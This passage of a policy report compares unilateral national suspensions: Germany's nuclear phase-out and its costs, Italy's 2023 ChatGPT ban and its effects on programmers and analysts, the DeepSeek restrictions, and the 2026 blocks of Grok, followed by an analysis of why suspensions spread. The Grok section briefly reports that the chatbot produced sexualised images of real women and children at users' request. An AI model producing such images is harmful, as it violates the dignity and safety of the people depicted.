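These requests brought letters, meetings and extra tests. None clearly persuaded a government to close a reactor that it would otherwise have kept.

### What replaced Germany's reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how closing ten reactors, eight in 2011 and two more by the end of 2017, changed Germany's electricity supply. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plant output, and used it to predict how much each plant would produce with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the closures. A simple before-and-after comparison would have hidden this effect because Germany was adding wind and solar power at the same time.

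The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Replacement | Extra electricity per year | Share of the lost nuclear output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 28.5 TWh | 54% |
| Net imports | 10.2 TWh | 19% |
| Gas | 8.3 TWh | 16% |
| Lignite and other sources | About 6 TWh | About 12% |

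Germany was a net exporter of electricity throughout these years, so the extra net imports mostly mean that it exported less than it otherwise would have. Wholesale prices rose by 3.9%, and power plants emitted 36 million tonnes (13%) more carbon dioxide a year.

The largest cost was to health. Coal plants emit sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, and Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They valued these deaths at $8.7 billion, out of a total cost of about $12 billion a year. A second estimate, based on air pollution monitors near the plants, was $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year at the same value per life. Both estimates indicate that the extra pollution increased deaths, but one is about twice the other, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

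The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), extended the data to 2019 and put the total cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. It still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile.

A rough check supports this. If Fukushima's three meltdowns are counted as one accident, the historical record implies that eight reactors would have a major accident about once in 580 years. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates of Fukushima's cost from $330 billion to $750 billion. Even if every accident were that expensive, closing eight reactors would avoid roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion of expected damage a year. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) derives a benefit of less than $200 million from the usual estimates. The rough figure is several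 times larger, but still well below the cost of closing the reactors. A German accident could be worse than Fukushima, where the wind carried much of the radioactivity out to sea, but it would have to be several times worse to change the conclusion.

### Would the reactors have held back renewables?

All these figures depend on what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors. Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, had already objected to comparisons that assume it would still have built as much wind and solar power. According to Morris, Germans had argued a decade earlier that the country was unlikely to build renewables if nuclear plants stayed online. Between 2010 and 2018, German wind and solar output rose by 91.8 TWh while nuclear output fell by 64.6 TWh. In France, which kept its reactors, wind and solar output grew by only 27.4 TWh.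 Morris also noted that German power-sector emissions fell by more than 15% between 2010 and 2017.

The fall in emissions does not contradict Jarvis and colleagues, since emissions can fall and still be higher than they would have been with the reactors running. The point about renewables is more serious. To test it, Jarvis and colleagues assumed that without the exit Germany would have produced 30 TWh less renewable electricity by 2017. They based this on the government's target for renewables in 2020, which rose from 30% to 35% of electricity after the exit decision. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says the published results hold even after accounting for faster investment in renewables.

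The 30 TWh figure may not be the upper limit they take it for, because the new target may understate how much the exit changed investors' expectations. But Morris's argument goes too far in the other direction. In 2010 Merkel's government planned to reach 30% renewables even while extending the reactors' lives, and it guaranteed wind and solar producers a price regardless of the market price. France had cheap nuclear electricity and a different subsidy policy, so we can't infer from its experience what Germany would have done.

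The estimated costs also depend on which nuclear schedule the 2011 decision is compared with. The plan from the early 2000s would already have closed the last reactor around 2022, so compared with that plan, the decision only brought some closures forward. Jarvis and colleagues compare it with the longer reactor lives that parliament had granted in late 2010. That is the right comparison for judging what Merkel changed in March 2011, but it attributes to her decision costs that Germany had been willing to accept a year earlier.

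Later estimates also depend heavily on such choices. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, estimates that the phase-out had added 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and caused 24,000 deaths by March 2026. That is about 63 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 36 million in Jarvis and colleagues. Some of the difference is justified because Germany closed seven more reactors after 2017. But the estimate also assumes that every reactor would have kept running for 15 years, which was unlikely for the oldest ones.

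The carbon figures may overstate the net rise in emissions. European power plants need an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the EU limits the total number of allowances, so extra emissions in Germany could force cuts elsewhere. This probably happened only to a small extent in the 2010s, because there was a large surplus of allowances. The limit also does not protect people who breathe the smoke, and their deaths make up most of the estimated cost.

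### Leakage

The German closures caused some leakage, mostly of risks and profits rather than nuclear power. No country built a reactor because Germany had closed one, and existing reactors abroad already ran most of the time. Higher imports and lower exports made up for about a fifth of the lost electricity. The Toulouse summary lists Denmark, France and the Czech Republic as important suppliers.

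Most of the risk stayed in Germany but changed from a small chance of a nuclear accident to a steady number of deaths from coal smoke. Some of the profit also stayed in Germany. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that annual operating profits fell by $1.6 billion at nuclear plants but rose by 64% at hard coal plants and 17% at lignite plants. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many coal and gas plants, which reduced their losses.

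Consumers in other countries also paid more. Grossi, Heim and Waterson (2017), in *The impact of the German response to the Fukushima earthquake*, found a significant rise in average German electricity prices. The rise was surprisingly large when demand not met by renewables was low. *Nonparametric Testing for Differences in Electricity Prices* (2017) found that a fixed price increase describes the effect poorly and that one varying with demand fits much better.

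In *Electricity Market Integration and the Impact of Unilateral Policy Reforms*, Grossi, Heim and colleagues (2018) studied the combined effect on neighbouring countries of Germany's nuclear exit, which raised prices, and its support for renewables, which lowered them. The effect was largest in France, where it cost consumers €3.15 billion a year, or nearly €50 per person. In an earlier version (2015), they estimated that the nuclear exit raised prices in neighbouring countries by up to 19%.

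The 19% is hard to reconcile with the 3.9% that Jarvis and colleagues found for Germany itself. The 19% is the highest figure for any neighbour, while the 3.9% is an average over almost seven years, during which companies had time to adapt. Jarvis and colleagues also assumed that prices abroad did not change, which they acknowledged probably made their estimate of import costs too low. The exact amount is uncertain, but French households clearly bore some of the cost of Germany's decision.

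Germany asked France and Belgium to close nuclear plants near its border, but if they had done so quickly, Germany would have had less electricity to import, at a higher price. A country that stops alone may want others to stop too for safety, even though it still relies on what they produce.

Germany's net electricity imports have risen significantly since it closed its last three reactors in April 2023, according to *A data-driven merit order* (2025). The closures were only part of the reason. Foreign electricity was also often cheaper than power from German coal plants, which had to buy expensive carbon allowances.

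### Who stayed out and who went back

By 2026 most of the countries that had turned away from nuclear power after Fukushima were moving back towards it. Taiwan counts among those that turned away, because a government elected in 2016 promised to close its reactors by 2025.

| Country | What it closed | Change of direction | Reactors available in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | All 17, the last three in April 2023 | None; the chancellor ruled out a return in March 2026 | 0 |
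| Belgium | Five of seven between 2022 and 2025 | Extended the other two to 2035; repealed its exit law in May 2025 | 2 |
| Switzerland | One of five, in 2019 | Dropped the 2034 date; government proposed in August 2025 to lift a ban on new plants | 4 |
| Italy | None left to close | Cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to allow nuclear power again | 0 |
| Taiwan | All six, the last in May 2025 | Changed the law to allow longer operation; studying a restart | 0 |
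| Japan | More than 20 of 54 for good | Restarted reactors from 2015; dropped its aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power in February 2025 | 15 restarted |

Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in a 2017 referendum. Existing plants can run as long as the regulator considers them safe. In 2016, voters had rejected a proposal to limit reactors to 45 years of operation.

In August 2025, three months after its Maanshan nuclear plant closed, Taiwan held a referendum on restarting it. About 74% of those who voted said yes, but they fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. In November the economics ministry accepted an assessment that a restart was feasible.

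Japan restarted reactors one at a time, as each met new safety rules and won local consent. In January 2026 the company that owned Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

Most of these governments said they were reconsidering because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made gas expensive and unreliable, and because they wanted to cut emissions. Their earlier decisions had also left them able to change course. Belgium could postpone closures, Switzerland could keep old reactors running, and Japan had never passed a law to close its reactors. Germany had the same reasons in 2022 but kept its last three reactors running for only another three and a half months. Most of its other reactors had been out of service for years, and their owners had begun dismantling them, so returning to nuclear power would have meant building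 new plants.

Germany did not persuade the other countries to stay out of nuclear power, but it has not returned to it either. In March 2026, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a revival of nuclear power. Germany's environment minister, Carsten Schneider, responded in his ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026), objecting to new subsidies for what he called a high-risk technology. DW's *Germany won’t return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reported the chancellor's position two days later.

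Germany has, however, become less willing to fight over other countries' reactors. It agreed with France that they would stop obstructing each other's energy policies and avoid discriminating among low-carbon technologies, according to Clean Energy Wire. DW reported that the German economy minister, Katherina Reiche, chose a meeting of pro-nuclear EU states over one of countries that want to expand renewables. French and German safety officials still meet regularly to discuss nuclear plants, most recently in July 2026, although only France intends to keep them.

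## National suspensions of AI services: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Since 2023, several countries have acted alone to suspend AI chatbots. Italy halted ChatGPT and then DeepSeek, South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok. These measures restricted access to finished products but did not stop any company from training a model.

### Italy halts ChatGPT

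The US company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a security fault let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting the data to train its models and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false information about individuals. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April.

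The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the regulator, and two days later it spoke to the regulator's board by video. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, including a public explanation of how it used data for training, a way for people to object, and a screen asking users their age. The other two, a plan for proper age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, could follow later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, as Fortune (2023) reported.

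OpenAI extended some of the changes well beyond Italy, although the Garante's minimum requirement for several of them covered only people connecting from Italy. OpenAI gave additional information to people across Europe and in some cases outside it, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the company also offered all Europeans a form to refuse the use of their data in training.

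No other EU country banned ChatGPT, although the same data protection law, the GDPR, applied in all of them. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries, and the EU's board of data protection authorities set up a task force in April 2023. The task force published only preliminary views, in May 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that only Italy's regulator reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's quick cooperation may have removed much of the reason for others to act, since a second country that banned ChatGPT in mid-April would have been demanding changes the company had already agreed to make.

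### The fine and the Irish office

In its final decision, in November 2024, Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported when the regulator announced the fine that December. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

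The central issue was which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR, a company deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main or only EU base on cross-border matters. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its formal case. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, but the court held that any case without a final decision had to move to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). Other national regulators had already sent their files there, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

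*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive. If the reasoning stands, it will be harder for one EU country acting alone to suspend an AI service on data protection grounds when the provider is established in the EU. National regulators can still take provisional measures in an emergency, but these are exceptional. A company with no recognised base in the EU can still face separate orders from every member state.

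The judgment does not affect the 2023 halt. That halt led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, while the fine took 20 months and was then overturned.

### What the ban did to Italian programmers

The ban created an unusual natural experiment for economists, because Italians lost ChatGPT overnight while their neighbours kept it. Three studies use records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each compares the change in Italy with the change in other countries over the same days, which cancels out anything that affected them all equally.

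*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban. Output here meant software releases, which are finished versions that other people can download, and the figure covered only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4% of these programmers published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on the site did not fall.

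Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than four times as many programmers, used broader measures of output and found no significant overall change. The margin of error allows for a fall of about 4% in the share of programmers producing something on a given day, so the ban is very unlikely to have halved Italian programmers' output.

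Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted more of their code. They suggest that the chatbot had been giving beginners faulty answers that they could not recognise. The evidence for the extra work is weak. After a correction for testing many outcomes, only one of the three measures of output remains statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. The result for accepted code survives that correction. However, the study counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as "less experienced", which could easily include veteran programmers.

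Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at a longer period. They followed programmers from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. During the ban, productivity fell by 6.4% and use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT.

| Study | Programmers | Period of the ban examined | Effect on output |
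|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First two working days | Releases down about 50% among programmers with an affiliation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | No significant change overall; up about 8% for newer accounts |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Down 6.4% |

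The longer study is probably the better guide to the effect of a month's suspension, since most programming projects take longer than four days. But over a longer period, Italy is also more likely to differ from France and Portugal for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. None of the three studies had data on which programmers had been using ChatGPT.

### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, classified listed Italian companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or assist with, then compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than the less exposed ones. The total value of the Italian market did not change significantly.

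Lost work cannot explain a 9% difference. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%, and no company lost that much from going without ChatGPT. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have made investors worry about future regulation, which would fit their finding that the shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. Some unrelated trouble among Italian technology companies that spring could also explain that finding.

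*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is more convincing than their earlier work because it compares analysts who cover the same companies. It found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts did, and that the Italian analysts' forecasts also became less accurate.

In Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, Bertomeu criticised the Garante for acting without consulting anyone affected or weighing costs against benefits. He was right that nobody had a chance to comment, and the urgency is hard to justify. The data leak had lasted nine hours and OpenAI had already repaired it, while the other objections had applied since November. The Garante could have sent its list of demands first and threatened a ban if OpenAI refused. But without a ban in place, OpenAI might not have met seven demands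 in under three weeks.

### Getting round the ban

Italians immediately began looking for ways around the ChatGPT ban, including virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's scale of 0 to 100 on the first working day of the ban, though the effect faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a user's location and are hard to block, rose by about 9% that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use, so they could not confirm that it rose along with the searches.

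Evasion of the ban was far from complete. The 2025 study of analysts ran their reports through software that detects AI-written text and found signs that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. Many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, so a programmer at home could get round the ban more easily than an analyst at a bank. Programmers could also use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology that the ban did not cover.

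### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot in January 2025 that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had faced similar objections and restored ChatGPT in Italy after four weeks. The DeepSeek ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, which attributes it to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

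South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder approach, recommending that DeepSeek suspend new downloads there, which it did from 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy for Korean users. Such a suspension stops a service from growing while causing almost no disruption, which may be why the two sides agreed on it.

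More governments acted against DeepSeek than had acted against ChatGPT, but most restricted only their own staff's use. Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices within about a week of the Italian order, and several South Korean ministries blocked it too. These governments were mainly worried about official information reaching China, and would probably have acted without Italy's example.

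In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent Germans' data to China. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it from their German app stores. Kamp could hardly have enforced a fine against a company in China, but Apple and Google do a lot of business in Germany.

All these measures applied only to DeepSeek's own service, and its models remained available in every country that had restricted it. DeepSeek publishes the models for anyone to download, so people could still run them on their own computers or use them through another company.

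### Grok

The suspensions of Grok in January 2026 came closest to a cascade. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI and is available within his social network, X. Around the turn of the year, users had it alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in sexualised poses or with little clothing. Indonesia was the first country to block it.

| Country | Block | Access restored |
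|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February, conditionally |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January |
| Philippines | Announced 15 January | 21 January |

Malaysia and the Philippines may have copied Indonesia, but it is impossible to tell from the dates, because the images were public and easy to understand, and every government had the same reason to act in the same week. Other authorities investigated without blocking the service. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January, and the European Commission on 26 January.

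On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes for any user worldwide, and that it would block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have contributed to the second change, but Britain and California were also pressing the company at the time. The Philippine block came too late to have caused it. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in early February, despite the new limits.

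After the company gave them assurances, the three countries lifted their blocks in the reverse of the order they had imposed them, much as regulators had done with the 737 MAX. Users could easily evade the blocks with a VPN, and all three countries left X accessible.

### Products stopped, training continued

In 2023, the Garante objected to how OpenAI had collected its training data, but its conditions allowed training to continue. OpenAI had to rely on users' consent or its own "legitimate interest", and let people object. The Garante did not ask OpenAI to withdraw its existing model, which remained in use outside Italy throughout the ban.

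Ireland went further in 2024. In June its regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. In August it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both halts covered the whole EU because the Irish regulator is the lead authority for both companies under the GDPR. They therefore fit the definition of a coordinated suspension better than a unilateral one.

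Both halts covered only one source of data, so the companies could keep training on everything else. Meta released new versions of its Llama models during its halt. It resumed training on European posts in May 2025, with clearer notices and an easier way to object, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

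## What made suspensions spread, and what stopped them

The table compares six suspensions. Adoption of a suspension is "general" when most of the countries using the product have suspended it. The harm to a holdout is what a country that keeps using the product suffers because others have stopped.

| | Boeing 787, 2013 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | AstraZeneca's vaccine, 2021 | Reactors after Fukushima, 2011 | ChatGPT, 2023 | Grok, 2026 |
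|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two battery failures | Second fatal crash | Rare blood clots | Three meltdowns in Japan | Data leak and privacy objections | Sexualised images of real people |
| First mover | United States | China | Austria (one batch), then Denmark | Germany | Italy | Indonesia |
| Did the certifying or joint body lead? | Yes | No, the FAA was among the last | No, the EMA advised against stopping | No body had the power | No | No such body |
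| Time to general adoption | About a day | Under three days | Five days, with several holdouts | Never | Never | Never; three countries in five days |
| Cost to a holdout | Unknown, since nobody held out | Lost routes, and blame if another aircraft crashed | Blame if another patient died | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Cost of suspending | About 50 aircraft idle | 387 aircraft idle | Slower vaccination in a pandemic | Replacing the lost electricity | Some lost work | Small |
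| Substitutes | Older aircraft | Older aircraft | Other vaccines, in short supply | Coal, gas and imports | VPNs and other AI tools | Other chatbots |
| How it ended | Together, after 100 days | One country at a time, over more than a year | Most resumed within days, then set different age limits | Permanent in Germany | Lifted after four weeks | Lifted one by one within about three weeks |

### What holding out cost

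Unilateral suspensions spread widely in two cases, the MAX and AstraZeneca's vaccine, and in both, holding out became uncomfortable. Airlines still flying the MAX lost routes. Ministers still using the vaccine risked little except blame, but that was enough to make Italy suspend it. Countries that kept their reactors after Germany's suspension in 2011, or kept ChatGPT after Italy's in 2023, lost nothing by not following.

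The DC-10 grounding of 1979 fits this pattern less well. European authorities broke with the FAA once they had an inspection programme they trusted, even though DC-10s were still barred from US airspace. Britain, a different kind of exception, kept using AstraZeneca's vaccine while most of its neighbours stopped, probably because millions of Britons had already received it and would have found a suspension more alarming than reassuring. Governments can be blamed for suspending as well as for not suspending, so the number of neighbours that have suspended is not enough to show how much pressure a government is under.

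It is also harder for a country to justify not joining a suspension when everyone uses the same product. A vaccine is much the same from country to country, whereas reactors differ in design and location. But Italy was alone in banning ChatGPT, even though the product and the data protection law were the same throughout the EU. Other regulators could open an inquiry and wait because nobody expected immediate deaths.

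A government that keeps using a technology that others have suspended usually says that its own situation is different. Hoffman and Durlak argue that after Fukushima, American and French policymakers put "symbolic distance" between their reactors and Japan's by treating the accident as a technical problem that better preparation would solve. The FAA had a similar argument in 2019. It reviewed safety reports from American operators of the MAX and found no systemic problem, according to its U.S. Senate testimony (*Senate Hearing 116-353*). That argument lasted three days, until satellite data linked the two crashes. The argument about reactors lasted much longer because only an accident at home could have refuted it, but it did not keep Germany's oldest reactors open.

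### Size, cost and substitutes

The size of the first country to act is not enough to make others follow. Germany was the EU's largest economy both in 2011, when it closed reactors and no other country did the same, and in 2021, when Italy, France and Spain followed its vaccine suspension within hours. It had new evidence to offer its neighbours only in 2021. Size probably does help when the evidence concerns every country. China's order grounded about a quarter of all MAXs, while Mongolia's covered a single aircraft. Small countries can also start a run of suspensions, as Austria and Denmark did with the vaccine.

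Cost and length do not fully explain which suspensions spread, though a cheap, short one ought to spread more easily. The promise of an EMA verdict within three days certainly made it easier to suspend the vaccine. But the ChatGPT ban did not spread even though it was cheap and short, and the MAX grounding spread despite being expensive. Regulators did not know in March 2019 that the grounding would last 20 months, so perhaps they expected it to be cheaper. The lockdowns of March 2020, however, were plainly going to be very costly, and they still spread through most rich countries in two weeks.

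Access to substitutes is a poor guide to whether a country suspended a technology. Shortages had already put European vaccination behind schedule, as *Europe’s Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science* reported, and governments still stopped using one of their few vaccines. South Africa paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine when it was using no other. China could easily have done without its reactors in 2011 but kept them running. Substitutes mattered more once a suspension had begun. Denmark and Norway could drop AstraZeneca's vaccine for good because they had others coming, whereas the Democratic Republic of Congo waited and lost most of its first doses.

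### Money already spent and money to be made

Money already invested in a technology does not fully explain whether countries suspended it. France had 58 reactors in 2011, which gave it an obvious reason not to close them, but Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates also kept their nuclear plans, although they had no reactors to lose. Germany closed plants that could have earned money for years, and airlines' heavy investment in the MAX did not prevent its grounding. Past spending is a weaker objection to a temporary halt than to a permanent one, because an idle aircraft can fly again.

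Gains to those who continue are harder to judge. The MAX groundings spread in under three days, too quickly for airlines still flying the plane to take many passengers from grounded rivals and so give their governments a reason to hold out. Power companies outside Germany profited from the German closures over several years, but they would have kept running their reactors anyway. None of these cases is a good test of what happens when a long suspension hands a valuable market to a rival. Even the MAX grounding is a poor test, because it ended during the pandemic.

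The consequences of not joining a suspension therefore explain the spread of suspensions better than any of the economic conditions do, particularly when the consequence is blame that could come within days. Economic conditions seem to matter more once a suspension has lasted long enough for people to notice its economic costs.

### Clustering does not prove copying

All of this assumes that countries were responding to one another rather than to a common shock. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On waves, clusters, and diffusion*, reserve the word "diffusion" for a process in which governments influence one another without coordinating, so a cluster of similar decisions does not by itself count as diffusion.

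If we know only the dates on which regulators grounded the MAX, we cannot tell whether they copied each other. The economist Charles Manski calls this the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both, and watching for longer would not help. Nor would the dates of twenty more groundings like that of the MAX tell us whether regulators copy each other.

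It is also unclear whom each regulator was watching. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows that researchers cannot infer people's reference groups, meaning the groups whose behaviour might influence them, from behaviour alone. In the MAX groundings, about half of the authorities that acted on Tuesday 12 March were in Europe, and no country on the American mainland acted before Wednesday, when seven did. Neighbours copying neighbours could explain that pattern, but not why Japan, Russia and Taiwan, which are all close to China, waited until Thursday. Those three could have been watching the FAA instead, but a researcher with enough freedom to choose the reference group can make almost any order look like imitation.

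Suspensions may also have clustered by region because neighbouring regulators had the same information. European regulators share information through EASA, and several in the Americas worked closely with the FAA. The regional order would be stronger evidence that countries copied their neighbours if they had followed neighbours with whom they shared no data, and if someone had predicted which countries would act first.

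Manski lists three sources of evidence on social influence: controlled experiments, people's own statements and their observed behaviour. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to ground aircraft, so the agencies' own statements are valuable here. These are most credible when they embarrass the agency making them, as the Italian agency's admission of a political choice did. The FAA's flattering account of its foreign counterparts deserves less weight.

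The other useful sign of copying is a reversal without new data. Italy's overnight reversal on the vaccine looks like copying. Canada's reversal on the MAX was just as quick but followed new satellite data, so it looks more like learning. This test can fail if a regulator has evidence it cannot publish. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, told the same Senate hearing that the country where an aircraft crashes controls the release of information from the investigation. We can therefore infer little from Ethiopia's silence in the first days about what other governments had learned privately.

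### Pandemic restrictions in March 2020

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied how restrictions spread among 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 15 January and 30 March 2020. Within two weeks in March, about 80% of these countries had adopted each of four measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events and restricting movement within the country. The measures spread this widely even though the countries had very different hospitals, populations and numbers of infections.

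The study followed each country from its first reported case and estimated what made it adopt a nationwide measure sooner. It used 138 adoptions, including public information campaigns. Each earlier adopter in the same region raised the rate of adoption by 32%. Five earlier adopters would therefore raise it about fourfold, though the margin of error runs from 1.9 to 8.6 times. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor, but countries with more hospital beds acted later and densely populated ones acted sooner.

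More democratic countries were slower to act but responded more strongly when other countries acted. By the study's estimates, each earlier adopter raised the rate of adoption by about a fifth in a country one standard deviation less democratic than the OECD average, and by about half in a country one standard deviation more democratic. One would expect this if politicians fear being blamed for lagging behind, because voters and newspapers can punish them more easily in more democratic countries.

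The 32% figure still makes the evidence for copying look stronger than it is. The number of earlier adopters can only rise, and it rose fastest in mid-March, when everyone was reading the same alarming news. The study counts days from each country's first case, so its basic model does not account for events that affected all countries on the same date. When Sebhatu and colleagues adjusted for the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, their main results did not change. But they left this adjustment out of the main analysis because it overlapped too much with the count of earlier adopters.

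They also found that adoptions in a country's own region mattered more than adoptions across the OECD, which a purely global shock would not explain. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because each country is a larger share of its region than of the OECD. Neighbours also tend to have outbreaks at about the same time, because they catch the virus from each other.

*The global viralization of policies* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and colleagues, 2021) covers 186 countries, 165 of which closed their schools nationwide by June 2020. The dates of countries' first reported COVID-19 cases had a standard deviation of 18 days, while the closure dates had a standard deviation of 7 days. Fourteen countries closed schools before reporting any case. If each government had waited a fixed time after its own first case, the closures would have been as spread out as the cases.

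So governments were clearly looking beyond their own borders, but it is less clear whether they were responding to each other or to the World Health Organization. Countries better prepared for epidemics closed schools later, perhaps because they had other ways to respond and less need to follow other countries. Among US states, the timing of lockdowns had no relation to what neighbouring states had done, so governments do not always copy their neighbours.

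### Stopping together, ending apart

Sebhatu and colleagues thought it likely that governments would also follow one another when lifting restrictions. The technology suspensions only partly support that prediction. The Chinese and American regulators grounded the MAX two days apart but cleared it more than a year apart, and the four large EU countries that stopped AstraZeneca's vaccine on the same day did not all resume with the same age limits. The same can happen with ordinary medicines. Norway and Sweden both withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, but Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it a second time in 1999, according to *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*.

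Countries often suspend a technology together but lift their suspensions at different times. One reason is that they all learn of a crash on the same day, but no comparable event shows them that the danger has passed. Sometimes an authority can provide one, as the EMA did with its verdict on the vaccine.

Resuming also involves more decisions than suspending. Before a grounded aircraft can fly again, a regulator must decide which repairs, how much training and whose tests are sufficient, and regulators can disagree on each of these. For vaccines, the right decision also depended on local conditions.

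Countries that suspended early often resumed late, as China did with the MAX, or never, as with AstraZeneca's vaccine in Denmark and Norway. The same caution may explain why they were quick to suspend and reluctant to resume, although Denmark and Norway also had deaths of their own to investigate.

How soon countries ended their groundings of the Boeing 787 and 737 MAX seems to have depended less on whether they agreed about the cause than on whether they accepted the certifying regulator's judgment that the repair was good enough. Japan followed the FAA in clearing the 787 before anyone had explained its battery failures. That does not fit Elwell's view, summarised in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Congress Questions Officials on Boeing 737 MAX and FAA Regulations*, that a grounding is easier to end when it has a definable reason. The MAX's fault was well understood, but some countries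 took more than a year longer than others to let it fly again.

Countries can also suspend a technology separately and resume using it together, as Britain and France did with Concorde. They probably found it easier to agree because each country had only one airline waiting for the modifications.

### The suspensions nobody remembers

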